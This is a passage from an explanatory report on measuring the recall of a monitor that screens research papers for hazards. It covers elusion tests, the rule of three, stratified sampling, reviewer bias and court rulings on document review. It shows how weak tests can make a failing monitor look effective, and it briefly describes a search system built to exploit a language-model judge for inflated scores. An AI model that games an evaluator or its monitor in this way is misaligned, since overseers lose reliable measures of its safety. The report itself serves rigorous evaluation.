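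The labels could agree closely and still be wrong. A model that gave 5 to every paper that mentioned a virus and 0 to everything else would have a perfect alpha, but its labels would be useless. Averaging three runs reduces random variation, but if the model misinterprets a technique, it will probably do so in all three.

Results from the study's second model, gpt-oss-120b, show that consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. On the criterion for pathogens with pandemic potential, its scores agreed across repeated runs slightly more than GPT-4.1's did, with an alpha of 0.84 against 0.78. But its average score over all the criteria was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. At least one of the models must be badly calibrated, and finding out which requires labels from experts, because repeated runs only measure consistency.

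### What a small labelling error does to a rare hazard

Suppose experts read a random sample of 10,000 papers from the null set, one of which is hazardous. They recognise that one, but they also wrongly call 1% of the harmless papers hazardous. About 100 of their 101 positives, or 99%, are therefore false. The true elusion is 0.01%, but the estimate from their labels is 1.01%, about a hundred times as high.

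If *e* is the true elusion, *s* is the share of hazards that the experts recognise and *f* is the share of harmless papers they wrongly call hazardous, the elusion they measure will average *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*. When *e* is much smaller than *f*, the result provides almost no information about the monitor, because it mostly measures how often the experts mistake harmless papers for hazardous ones.

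The effect on recall is just as severe. If the same experts labelled every paper in the invented year, they would call about 4,950 harmless papers in the null set hazardous, along with the five hazards the monitor missed. Among the flagged papers, they would count 95 hazards, of which 45 are real and about 50 are false. A monitor with a true recall of 90% would therefore appear to have a recall of 95 / 5,050, or about 2%.

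Errors in the other direction, where experts overlook real hazards, make the monitor look better than it is. If the experts recognised only 59% of hazards, like the average reviewer in the legal study, they would overlook 41% of the monitor's misses. If the sample contained only one hazard, they would either find it or wrongly report that the monitor had missed nothing.

The usual remedy for false positives is adjudication, in which more senior or better-informed experts re-examine the doubtful labels. Here they would need to re-read only the 101 positives, preferably with the full papers and the written definition at hand. If they too mislabeled 1% of the harmless papers they read, about one false positive would remain alongside the real hazard. The measured elusion would then be about twice the true figure instead of about a hundred times.

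That calculation assumes the adjudicators make different mistakes from the first readers. If an ambiguous definition led the first reader to mislabel a paper, it may well mislead the adjudicator too. Adjudicating only the papers labelled dangerous also misses any hazard that the first reader labelled harmless.

Grossman and Cormack mention another possibility, a majority vote by three or more reviewers, which they say is rare in practice. If three independent readers each recognised 59% of hazards and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers, a majority vote would cut the false positives in the sample from 100 to about three, but would raise the share of hazards caught only from 59% to 63%.

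A monitor's evaluators would do better to send a paper to adjudication if any of the three readers flagged it. About 93% of the hazardous papers would then reach the adjudicators, who would have to read roughly 300 of the 10,000 papers. Most of the work would be in the first round, which requires 30,000 readings.

### Whether reviewers should see the system's verdict

Lawyers disagree about how much the people checking a system should know. Grossman and Cormack want the review to be blind. In their protocol, an expert receives a shuffled mix of documents the system selected and documents that it or a human reviewer rejected. The expert does not know which group a document came from, how anyone labelled it before, or what score the software gave it. They argue that knowing these things influences reviewers whatever their motives, and cite evidence that even the order of the documents can affect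 judgements.

Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a blind first pass, but they would add a second pass in which reviewers see where they disagreed with the system and may change their labels, logging every change. The second pass is meant to catch genuine mistakes, which matter in the calculation above. If 100 of the 101 positives are false, someone has to remove them before the elusion figure is useful.

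Because the second pass covers only disagreements, any label a reviewer changes moves towards the system's answer, and the system's measured performance can only improve. Nobody rechecks cases where the reviewer and the system made the same mistake. In the null-set sample, all 101 positive labels contradict the monitor. A reviewer who deferred to the monitor would remove the 100 false labels and might also remove the real one, leaving a measured elusion of zero.

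The vendor Relativity employs three of the five people who propose this method, and a sceptic might point out that the second pass can only help Relativity's product. However, the log is a real safeguard because an outsider can use it to recalculate recall with the original labels.

To correct mistakes in the labels without revealing the research monitor's verdicts, the evaluator can give the 101 positives to a new expert, mixed with papers that the first reader considered harmless and some that the monitor flagged. The new expert doesn't know which papers are in dispute, and so can't defer to the monitor. An unblinded discussion could still follow to work out why the monitor missed something, as long as it doesn't change the labels used for the published figure.

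Blinding is harder when hazards are this rare. A reader who has seen 2,000 harmless papers in a row will expect the next one to be harmless. Mixing in flagged papers helps by giving the reader some real hazards to find.

### Whether a language model may supply the labels

Having a language model produce the reference labels would cost far less than paying experts to read 500,000 papers, and the model might also be more thorough. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which a generative AI system had a recall of 96%, compared with about 55% for human reviewers. The result of any such comparison depends on who decided which documents were relevant, and on whether those labels were independent of both the AI system and the human reviewers.

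Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued for several years about whether language models should judge the results. In 2023, Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues described a range of arrangements, from people making every judgement with some help from software to models making every judgement alone, and set out the case for and against full automation. Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued in 2024 that models should not make the judgements. If a model's answers count as the truth, a system better than the model will lose marks wherever it is right and the model is wrong.

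Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, who had worked with Faggioli on the earlier paper, objected that such evaluations are also easy to game. They built a search system to exploit a language-model judge, and it received inflated scores. An operator could accidentally do the same by revising a monitor's prompt until a model judge gave its results high scores.

In the extreme case, a monitor uses the same model and prompt to flag papers and to produce the reference labels. Its measured recall would then be 100%, apart from random variation between runs, like that of Grossman and Cormack's copy of the reference labels. Using a different model for the labels helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the monitor finds 45 of 50 hazards, and a second model labels those 45 as hazards but only one of the five that the monitor missed. Measured against the second model's labels, recall is 45 / 46,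 or 98%, although the true figure is 90%. Two models trained on much of the same text could easily miss the same hazards, such as a new technique that few papers had described as dangerous.

Human experts share blind spots too, and a good model may recognise hazards that a tired reader would overlook. A model can therefore serve as an extra reader, with human experts reviewing the papers it flags along with those flagged by other readers. It could search every paper the monitor did not flag and find misses that a random sample would almost certainly not contain. These count as real misses once the experts confirm them. If the model finds none, the operator still needs human labels on a random sample of the papers that neither model flagged, either to check the model's answers or to correct them statistically.

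## What does an elusion test prove?

In an ordinary lawsuit, a good result on an elusion test can be strong evidence that the search was thorough. But research hazards are so rare that a sample of the typical size will usually contain none, even if the monitor has missed every one.

### From a sample to a recall figure

The test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of *n* items from the null set, giving every item the same chance of selection.
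2. Have qualified people label the sample without knowing how the system classified each item.
3. Divide the number of relevant items in the sample by *n*. This is the estimated elusion.
4. Multiply the elusion by the size of the null set to estimate how many relevant items the system missed.
5. Divide the number of relevant items the system found by the number found plus the number missed. This is the estimated recall.

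Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents. An earlier sample suggested that 2% of them, or 10,000, were relevant. The software labels 8,500 documents as relevant. Lawyers read 1,500 of the other 491,500 and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. That implies the software missed about 3,290 relevant documents among the 491,500. If there are 10,000 relevant documents in total, the software found the other 6,710, so its recall was 67%.

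But 10 is a small count, and another random sample of 1,500 could easily have contained 6 relevant documents or 15. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion runs from about 0.35% to 1.2%. (Over many repeated samples, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) The software could therefore have missed between 1,720 and 5,900 relevant documents, and its recall could be between 41% and 83%. Ahmadia and colleagues consider this wide range unavoidable when richness is low, since 1,500 documents is already a lot to read.

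Their calculation also treats the total of 10,000 as known, although it is an estimate from a sample, with its own margin of error. The lawyers could avoid relying on it by checking how many of the 8,500 selected documents were relevant. If they confirmed 6,710, the range for recall would narrow to between 53% and 80%. A monitor's operator can more easily count the hazards it found, because people read every flagged item anyway.

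A review's recall depends on how many relevant documents it found as well as on its elusion. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, compares two reviews that each left 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contained five relevant ones, so each review probably missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. The first review had found 30,000 relevant documents, which puts its recall between 91% and 99%. The second had found only 4,000, so its recall could be as low as 57%.

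### When the sample contains nothing relevant

A clean sample (one with no relevant items) gives an estimated elusion of zero and an estimated recall of 100%. Neither figure is believable, because the sample may have missed the relevant items. A clean sample is more useful for calculating an upper limit on the elusion.

Suppose a share *p* of the null set is relevant. Each randomly drawn item is irrelevant with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* items are irrelevant with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

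(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a clean random sample of *n* documents supports a claim that elusion is at most 3/*n*. If the true elusion were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean. A clean sample of 300 documents therefore supports a claim of at most 1%, and a clean sample of 150 supports a claim of at most 2%.

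Medical researchers use the same rule for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations with no deaths or injuries, for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication may still have a true complication rate of 1%.

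Some calculators give a higher limit than the rule of three for the same data. GraphPad's statistics help page *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains why. A standard 95% interval has two ends and leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each. Elusion cannot be below zero, so with a clean sample only the upper end can be wrong, and the "95%" limit is actually a 97.5% limit. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the derivation gives about 3.7/*n*. For a clean sample of 2,400, the upper limit is 0.125% by the rule of three and 0.15% by the two-sided method. Either is acceptable if the evaluator states which method was used. The calculations below use the rule of three, which favors the monitor by giving a lower limit.

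### Where the sample of 2,400 comes from

Many elusion tests use a sample of about 2,400 documents, a number that comes from the standard formula for opinion polls. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, a pollster needs a sample of

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The formula requires the largest sample when *p* is 50%, so pollsters who don't know *p* use that value to be safe. With a margin of two percentage points, it gives a sample size of 2,401. Calculators that adjust for the size of the collection or round differently give slightly different answers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the parties in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the 2012 case in which a US court first approved machine learning for document review, agreed to a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection. Samples of similar size became common in elusion tests too.

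Grossman and Cormack call the reasoning behind this convention "specious". The margin is two percentage points of everything sampled, not 2% of the relevant items. In the invented year, two percentage points of the null set would be about 9,900 papers, but the whole collection contains only 50 hazards.

The real uncertainty is smaller than two points when the proportion is close to zero, but it can still be far too large. Grossman and Cormack give the example of Canada, where about 617 people, or 0.0017% of the population, receive a cancer diagnosis each day. If a pollster asked 2,400 people whether they had received a diagnosis that day, probably none would say yes, and the pollster could conclude only that the national total was below about 57,000. Hazards make up an even smaller share of the invented year's null set, at 0.001%.

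Ahmadia and colleagues also warn about the number 385, which is often said to be a large enough sample to measure recall to within five percentage points. The sample needs 385 relevant documents, because recall is a share of the relevant documents only. At the prevalence in the invented year, a random sample would have to contain about 3.85 million papers to include 385 hazards, but the year has only 500,000.

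Even so, a sample of 2,400 can be adequate in a lawsuit. Suppose a search has found 8,000 relevant documents and left about 490,000 in the null set. A clean sample of 2,400 limits the misses to about 610, so recall is at least about 93%. Grossman and Cormack propose a total sample of 2,400 for most cases, with 1,600 drawn from the documents the software excluded. They acknowledge that a clean result gives only a coarse upper limit.

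### The test in the invented year

The monitor in the invented year found 45 hazards and left 494,955 papers in the null set. If its operator reads 2,400 of these and finds no hazards, the elusion could still be as high as 0.125%, or about 620 missed hazards. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that recall is at least 45 / 665, or about 7%, even though the true recall is 90%.

The clean result was also nearly certain in advance, because a sample of 2,400 from a null set with only five hazards has a 98% chance of containing none of them. A monitor that flagged nothing, and so missed all 50 hazards, would still have a 79% chance of a clean sample. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that a monitor works.

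Finding a hazard in the sample would not help much either. Each sampled paper represents about 206 papers in the null set, so one hazard would give an estimate of about 206 misses and 18% recall. Estimated recall would be 100% if the sample contained no hazards and at most 18% otherwise, so it could not be close to 90%.

The operator can calculate how large a sample it would need by working backwards from the desired recall, as ACEDS recommends. In ACEDS's example, a party has found 4,000 relevant documents and wants to show a recall of at least 75%. It can have missed at most 1,333 relevant documents, which is 1.33% of its 100,000 unread documents. A sample of 1,078 unread documents with no more than seven relevant ones would be enough to show that recall is at least 75%.

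For recall to be at least 90%, the monitor can have missed at most five hazards, or 0.001% of the null set. By the rule of three, the operator would have to read about 300,000 papers from the null set and find them all harmless to show this with 95% confidence.

This overstates the requirement, because the rule assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the null set. Each paper the operator reads leaves fewer unread papers that could contain a hazard. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without replacement. To guarantee 90%, the operator must rule out six or more misses. If it reads a share *q* of the null set, the chance that the sample contains none of six hazards is about (1 − *q*)⁶. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 39%, or about 195,000 papers.

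The table shows what clean samples of different sizes would guarantee. The hours are based on a rate of 20 papers an hour, the lower of the rates quoted earlier for legal reviewers.

| Papers read, all harmless | Hours of reading | Most hazards that could remain | Guaranteed recall | Chance of a clean sample if the true recall is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 120 | about 620 | 7% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 146 | 24% | 90% |
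| 50,000 | 2,500 | 28 | 62% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 13 | 78% | 32% |
| 195,000 | 9,750 | 5 | 90% | 8% |

The last column shows a further difficulty. A monitor with a true recall of 90% would have only an 8% chance of a clean sample of 195,000, because a sample that large would contain about two of its five misses on average. The operator could spend nearly 10,000 hours on the test and almost certainly fail to prove something true. To have a good chance of demonstrating 90% recall this way, the monitor would need to have missed almost nothing. (Designs that concentrate the reading on the most suspicious papers can need far fewer readings.)

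All these figures assume that the readers recognise every hazard in the sample. If they recognise only a share *s* of hazards, the upper limit on elusion rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*). With readers who recognise 59%, the average in the legal study that Grossman and Cormack cite, a clean sample of 2,400 could leave up to about 1,050 hazards missed instead of 620. The test also covers only papers the monitor did not flag, so it cannot detect hazards that the monitor flagged and a human reviewer then dismissed.

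### What the bioRxiv control can show

Sharma and colleagues assembled a control set of 500 preprints from the 50,352 that their keyword filter had discarded, which is the same design as an elusion test of the filter. Even if all 500 were truly harmless, the rule of three would give an upper bound on elusion of 0.6%, or about 300 hazardous papers among those discarded.

Whether 300 misses would be a lot depends on how many hazards the filter kept, which is unknown. GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints it scored. If it flagged the rest of the 2,361 at the same rate and every flagged paper were hazardous, the filter would have kept about 550 hazards, and its guaranteed recall would be about 65%. If only one flagged paper in ten were hazardous, the guarantee would fall to about 15%. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that any of the flagged papers are dangerous, so the lower figure may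 be closer to the truth. Both figures are illustrative and leave out any hazards among the kept papers that GPT-4.1 didn't flag.

The limit of about 300 also depends on assumptions that favour the filter. Only language models scored the 500 papers, and some may have reached the flagging threshold. One confirmed hazard among the 500 would raise the limit to about 480. If all the scores were low but the models recognised only half of all hazards, the limit would be about 600.

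Expert labels would remove most of this doubt with a modest amount of work. At 20 abstracts an hour, one expert could read the 500 in about 25 hours. Reading 5,000 would take about 250 hours and, if all were harmless, would lower the limit to about 30. The equivalent test in the invented year would take much longer, mainly because the null set there is ten times as large.

### *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*

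An elusion test led to a dispute in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent lawsuit over fans worn around the neck. *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (Favro, 2023) describes the dispute. Favro was the special master, whom the court had appointed to settle the parties' arguments over evidence.

Deal Genius had to repeat an inadequate search of its emails. It handed over 54 documents from the new search, then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the null set and found two that were relevant. O2COOL then asked it to search the null set for documents that mentioned necks, fans and either of two named people. The search returned 28 documents, all of which Deal Genius agreed were relevant. O2COOL requested the same search without the term "neck", which returned 18 more documents. Deal Genius refused to review these, but Favro ordered it to.

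Favro calculated an elusion of 0.08%. The null set had by then grown to 662,502 documents, for reasons Deal Genius did not explain, so he estimated that about 530 documents had been missed. He found it striking that the sample contained none of the 28 documents from the targeted search. He thought this raised questions about the test's reliability, and that the many irrelevant documents in the null set had skewed the sample.

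But the two results are consistent. If about 530 relevant documents remained, it is unsurprising that a well-chosen search found 28 of them. The sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had about an 89% chance of containing none of those 28. Irrelevant documents make the relevant ones rarer, which makes the estimate from a random sample less precise but does not bias it. Two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 are compatible with anywhere from about 60 to 1,800 in the null set that Deal Genius sampled.

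The estimate itself was a better reason for Favro to order more searching. If the 54 documents were all that Deal Genius had found, 530 misses would mean a recall of roughly 10%. But Deal Genius had produced over 2,000 other documents earlier in the dispute, and if those were all relevant and counted as found, recall would be about 80%. Elusion is 0.08% in both cases, and the order includes no recall calculation.

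The order notes that parties may agree to stop searching when elusion falls below a benchmark, such as 2%, but that more searches may be worthwhile when relevant documents are rare. A 2% benchmark would be useless for a research monitor, because even the monitor that flags nothing would pass with its elusion of 0.01%.

Targeted searching finds individual misses much faster than random sampling. At the elusion rate in the sample, Deal Genius would have had to read over 30,000 random documents to find 28 relevant ones. The targeted search also suggested why the original queries had failed, since adding two people's names brought up relevant emails. O2COOL could propose those names because it knew what it was trying to prove. Grossman and Cormack recommend such searches and compare them to audit sampling in accounting, where an auditor examines the transactions most likely to be wrong. They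 say the method can work very well when relevant documents are rare and the searcher can anticipate what the hard-to-find ones look like.

The operator of a research monitor could search its null set for newly named techniques, papers that cite a confirmed hazard, or other work by the same authors. Every hazard these searches find is a proven miss. But they cannot show how many others remain, because they cover only the places somebody thought to look. If they find nothing, the operator may have chosen the wrong words, as the paralegals did in Blair and Maron's experiment.

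A targeted search therefore gives a minimum for the number of misses, while a random sample gives a maximum. Suppose the operator in the invented year found all five missed hazards by searching and found none in a random sample of 2,400. The operator would know that the monitor's recall was at most 90%, but could say with 95% confidence only that it was at least about 7%.

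## Why can one system have two very different recall figures?

A recall figure covers only the stages of a search that were tested. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a study in which a document review had 100% recall according to an elusion test, but 64% according to a random sample of the whole collection. The elusion test covered only documents that the software had never shown to a reviewer, but most of the relevant documents that the review missed were probably ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

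### How losses multiply

In a typical large lawsuit, the searching party hands over a relevant document only if it matches the search terms, the software selects it and a reviewer recognises it as relevant. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which each stage has a recall of 85%. The search terms match 85% of the relevant documents, the software selects 85% of those (72% of the original total), and the reviewers recognise 85% of those the software selected, so end-to-end recall is 61%. If each stage had a recall of 70%, end-to-end recall would be 34%.

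The 85% figure is accurate for the software, but a party that reported only that figure would overstate the recall of its search by 24 percentage points. Grossman and Cormack advise lawyers to skip the search terms when they can, because two stages with 85% recall each would together find 72% of the relevant documents.

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the evaluator measures each stage on the items that reached it. Suppose that a keyword filter and a language model, tested separately on all 50 hazards in the invented year, each catch 40. Multiplying 80% by 80% suggests that the two in sequence would catch 32. But they will catch 40 if both miss the same ten obscurely worded papers, and only 30 if each misses a different ten. An operator therefore can't multiply a filter's recall by a model's benchmark score without knowing how much their misses overlap.

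### The Redgrave study

Robert Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not if it merely mentioned opioid sales.

One review used active learning, in which software ranks the documents, people read from the top of the ranking, and the software learns from each decision. A team of 24 reviewers spent 1,123 hours on it. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says the company ran this review under Redgrave's supervision and that the reviewers did not know they were in a study. The other review used aiR for Review, a language-model product, and took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time.

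An expert then read 1,000 randomly chosen documents from the whole collection without knowing how either review had classified them. He judged 73 relevant. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* and Keeling's *Results Are In* report the results.

| | Active learning with 24 reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall according to the elusion test | 100% | not applicable |
| Recall in the whole-collection sample | 64% | 88% |
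| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Relevant share of everything rejected | 3% | 1% |
| Hours of human work | 1,123 | 18 |

The active-learning review found 47 of the 73 relevant documents, and the language model found 64. With so few documents, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at roughly 53% to 74% for the review and 78% to 93% for the model. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the model's lead.

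The elusion test produced a recall of 100% because a sample of the documents that the software had never shown to reviewers contained nothing relevant. The Redgrave team, quoted in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, blames the reviewers for the missing documents. Once a reviewer had rejected a relevant document, it could no longer appear in a sample of unread documents. The software also learned from each wrong rejection as if it were correct.

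The numbers mostly support this explanation. The active-learning review missed 26 of the 73 relevant documents, which suggests about 1,170 misses in the whole collection. Even if the team had sampled only 400 unread documents, finding no relevant ones would have limited the misses among all unread documents to about 340. The rest must have been among the documents that people had read.

This reasoning assumes that whoever labelled the elusion sample could recognise a relevant document. Cameron describes the test as the human team's own quality check, and that team had just overlooked a third of the relevant material. The elusion sample may therefore have contained relevant documents that the team failed to recognise.

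Keeling's elusion figure of 3% for the same review seems to conflict because it covers everything the review rejected, including documents that people had read. To interpret an elusion figure, a reader needs to know which documents the sample came from.

The comparison between 64% and 88% is also uneven, because the 64% includes the reviewers' mistakes, whereas the 88% describes the model's selections before anyone has read them. The model's precision was 29%, so most of its selections were irrelevant, and many lawyers would want people to read them before handing anything over. If those people recognised only 64% of the relevant documents among them, end-to-end recall would fall to about 56%. They might do better if they could see the model's reasoning, but the study did not test this. A research monitor has the same final stage, in which analysts read whatever the model flags.

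The expert's labels were imperfect too. After the blind reading, he reread 151 documents that he had rejected and the model had selected, with the model's reasoning and citations in front of him. He changed ten to relevant and six to "borderline". With those ten counted as relevant, the model found 74 of 83 relevant documents (89%), and the active-learning review found between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had included. The model's recall is still higher, but Cameron points out that nobody showed the expert arguments against the documents he had accepted. No second expert judged whether the model's reasoning had corrected his mistakes or merely persuaded him.

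Relativity makes both products and has an obvious interest in the newer one doing well. It distributes the study through its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it calls the study independent, and it published Keeling's summary on its blog. Its interest in the newer product doesn't explain the elusion test result as easily, because that result casts doubt on a check built into the older product. The recall formula on the help page *Project Validation statistics* leaves out documents that reviewers have already coded as not relevant.

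### Sampling every group

A random sample of the whole collection worked for Redgrave because about 7% of the documents were relevant. When relevant documents are rarer, a stratified sample makes better use of reading time. The evaluator divides the collection into groups, or strata, according to what happened to each document, and draws a separate random sample from each group.

The best-known design comes from an antitrust lawsuit against chicken producers. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, approved a protocol that Grossman wrote as special master, and other courts have since imposed it. When a party has used software to choose which documents people read, it must sample:

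- 500 documents that the review accepted as relevant;
- 500 that a human reviewer rejected;
- 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody read them.

A lawyer who knows the case reviews all 3,000 sampled documents blind, in one mixed set, and labels each as relevant or not. The party then multiplies the relevant share of each sample by the size of its group to estimate how many relevant documents the group contains. Recall is the estimate for the accepted group divided by the sum of the estimates for all three groups. If the party used no software, it samples 2,500 rejected documents instead, so the lawyer still reviews 3,000.

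ACEDS applies this design to an invented collection of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test would use only the bottom row and assume that reviewers made no mistakes. It would estimate recall as 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. The stratified estimate is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

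Nearly all of the fall comes from the documents that reviewers rejected. Removing the 25,000 wrongly accepted documents would lower the estimate only from 76% to 74%. The example is extreme because it assumes 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who often want the other side to search more thoroughly. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 10% of rejected documents are relevant in practice. At that rate, recall in the example would be 59%, still well below the elusion test's estimate.

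ACEDS notes that such mistakes can build up when the instructions change partway through a review or when reviewers are replaced. For example, if lawyers broaden the definition of relevance in the third week, reviewers may never go back to the documents rejected in the first two.

Even the chicken protocol leaves out any keyword search done before the review. It defines the collection as the documents that remain after that search, and it assumes that somebody has already established that this collection is complete. If the keywords kept only half of the relevant documents, a review with 70% recall under the protocol would have an end-to-end recall of 35%. Grossman and Cormack later added a fourth group to their model protocol, a sample of 1,600 documents that the keywords had removed. Their version still assumes that the party collected everything it should have.

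Under the protocol, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but that range is not a pass mark. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important and contain anything new. This would matter even more for a research monitor, where missing one paper on a new way to make a toxin could be worse than missing five that repeat a known result.

### Elusion and stratified estimates on the same reviews

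In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues tried both kinds of test in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for material on ten broad requests, once with a leading vendor's active-learning tool and once with a rival tool based on Grossman and Cormack's method. To check the vendor's tool, the original reviewers labelled an elusion sample, and an independent reviewer later labelled the same sample. An independent reviewer also labelled a blind stratified sample for six of the requests before a settlement ended the work.

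| Request | Elusion test, original reviewer | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave higher recall estimates than the stratified samples on five of the six requests, by 16 to 36 percentage points. On request 4, the elusion test gave the lower estimate, so the error can be in either direction.

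The results also depended heavily on who read the elusion sample. Changing the reader lowered estimated recall from 91% to 40% on request 9 and raised it from 67% to 93% on request 7. O'Halloran and colleagues explain that when relevant documents are rare, a handful of labels can change the estimate drastically. Using an independent reader is good practice, but on these figures it did not make the elusion test reliable.

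O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using the elusion test. Two of the five, Grossman and Cormack, hold the trademark on "Continuous Active Learning", the name of the rival method, and a patent on a related one. Their tool had higher recall than the vendor's on all six requests. The other three worked for Grant Thornton Ireland, which wanted to convince the court that the rival tool would do no worse than the one the opposing side was using.

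A preference for one tool would not by itself explain why two tests of the vendor's tool produced such different recall figures. However, Grossman wrote the stratified protocol that the study recommends. The team promised to release the reviewers' decisions, which would let outsiders recalculate the figures.

The study also overstates the benefit of stratified sampling. It says that a small sample of unread documents will rarely contain anything relevant, and that the stratified test solves this problem. But that test sampled only 1,600 of the documents that neither tool had shown to a reviewer. If a sample of 1,600 contains no relevant documents, its margin of error is just as wide when it is one part of a test as when it is the whole test.

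### The groups in a research monitor

The monitor in the invented year flagged 45 of the 50 hazards. Suppose analysts then dismissed nine of those 45 as false alarms, and the five hazards the monitor missed dropped out at three different stages.

| What happened to the item | Items | Hazards among them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and confirmed by an analyst | 36 | 36 |
| Flagged, but dismissed by an analyst | about 5,009 | 9 |
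| Scored low by the language model | 40,000 | 1 |
| Never retrieved in full text | 9,955 | 1 |
| Removed by the keyword filter | 445,000 | 3 |

The filter kept 47 of the 50 hazards (94%), the monitor obtained the full text of 46 of those (98%), the model flagged 45 of the 46 (98%), and the analysts confirmed 36 of the 45 (80%). End-to-end recall was therefore 36 out of 50, or 72%, which is the product of the four rates. The operator could truthfully advertise a model with 98% recall even though the monitor as a whole missed 14 of the 50 hazards.

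Even a perfect elusion test would not correct this. If experts read all 494,955 papers in the null set and made no mistakes, they would find five hazards. The operator would calculate a recall of 36 / 41, or 88%, and would still not know about the nine hazards its own analysts had dismissed.

Those nine are the easiest to recover, because about one dismissed paper in 560 is hazardous, compared with one in 99,000 in the null set. The dismissed papers are few enough for a second reader to read in full, which would take about 250 hours, as long as the first reading took. A sample of 500, as in the chicken protocol, would have a 39% chance of containing none of the nine. If the second reader recognised six of the nine, end-to-end recall would rise from 72% to 84%. This reading should also be blind, with some confirmed hazards mixed in. A second expert can check all 36 confirmed papers, because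 any false alarms among them inflate the number of hazards found.

The other groups need different checks. Operators can test the model by reviewing a sample of the papers it scored low, and test the keywords by reviewing a sample of the papers the filter removed. Sharma and colleagues' control set of discarded biology preprints is a sample of the second kind. Operators could also follow Grossman and Cormack's advice and drop the keyword filter, but that would require more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

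For papers the monitor never retrieved in full, the operator has to obtain the full text of a sample for an expert to label, which may mean buying articles. Labelling from abstracts would be cheaper, but the expert could miss a hazard described only in the methods section. Papers the monitor never found are in none of the five groups, so no sample of its records can include them.

Reading the dismissed papers would also leave the largest group, the 445,000 papers that the keyword filter removed, almost untested. Even if the second reader recovered all nine dismissed hazards, finding no hazards in a sample of 2,000 of the filtered-out papers would guarantee an end-to-end recall of only about 6%, similar to the figure from the elusion test of the whole null set.

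## What have courts required parties to measure and disclose?

No US rule requires a party to run an elusion test, draw a stratified sample or reach a particular recall. Judges decide in each case whether a search was good enough and how much the other side may learn about its errors. Since 2018, several judges have ordered parties to sample the documents they rejected. But in June 2026, a California judge let LinkedIn keep its error estimates private. Two days later, another judge on the same court ordered Uber to hand over documents that could show whether its software had been trained on bad labels.

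### The standard of a reasonable search

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a lawyer to sign the party's response, certifying that it is complete and correct to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a "reasonable inquiry". They also require the search to be proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the documents would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

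Neither requirement mentions recall. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that the rules don't explain how to tell whether a search succeeded, and that federal courts have ruled on the question too rarely and too narrowly to settle it. In 2024, for example, a judge in the litigation over social media addiction among adolescents ordered each side to take reasonable steps to validate its review, but did not specify them. Judges might disagree about whether the same recall is enough, depending on what is at stake and what a better search would cost.

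### From approving the software to sampling what it rejected

In 2012, many lawyers doubted that courts would accept document review by software. Judge Andrew Peck told them in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* that they no longer needed to worry about being the "guinea pig" (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). His opinion also discussed checking a random sample of the documents the software had marked irrelevant.

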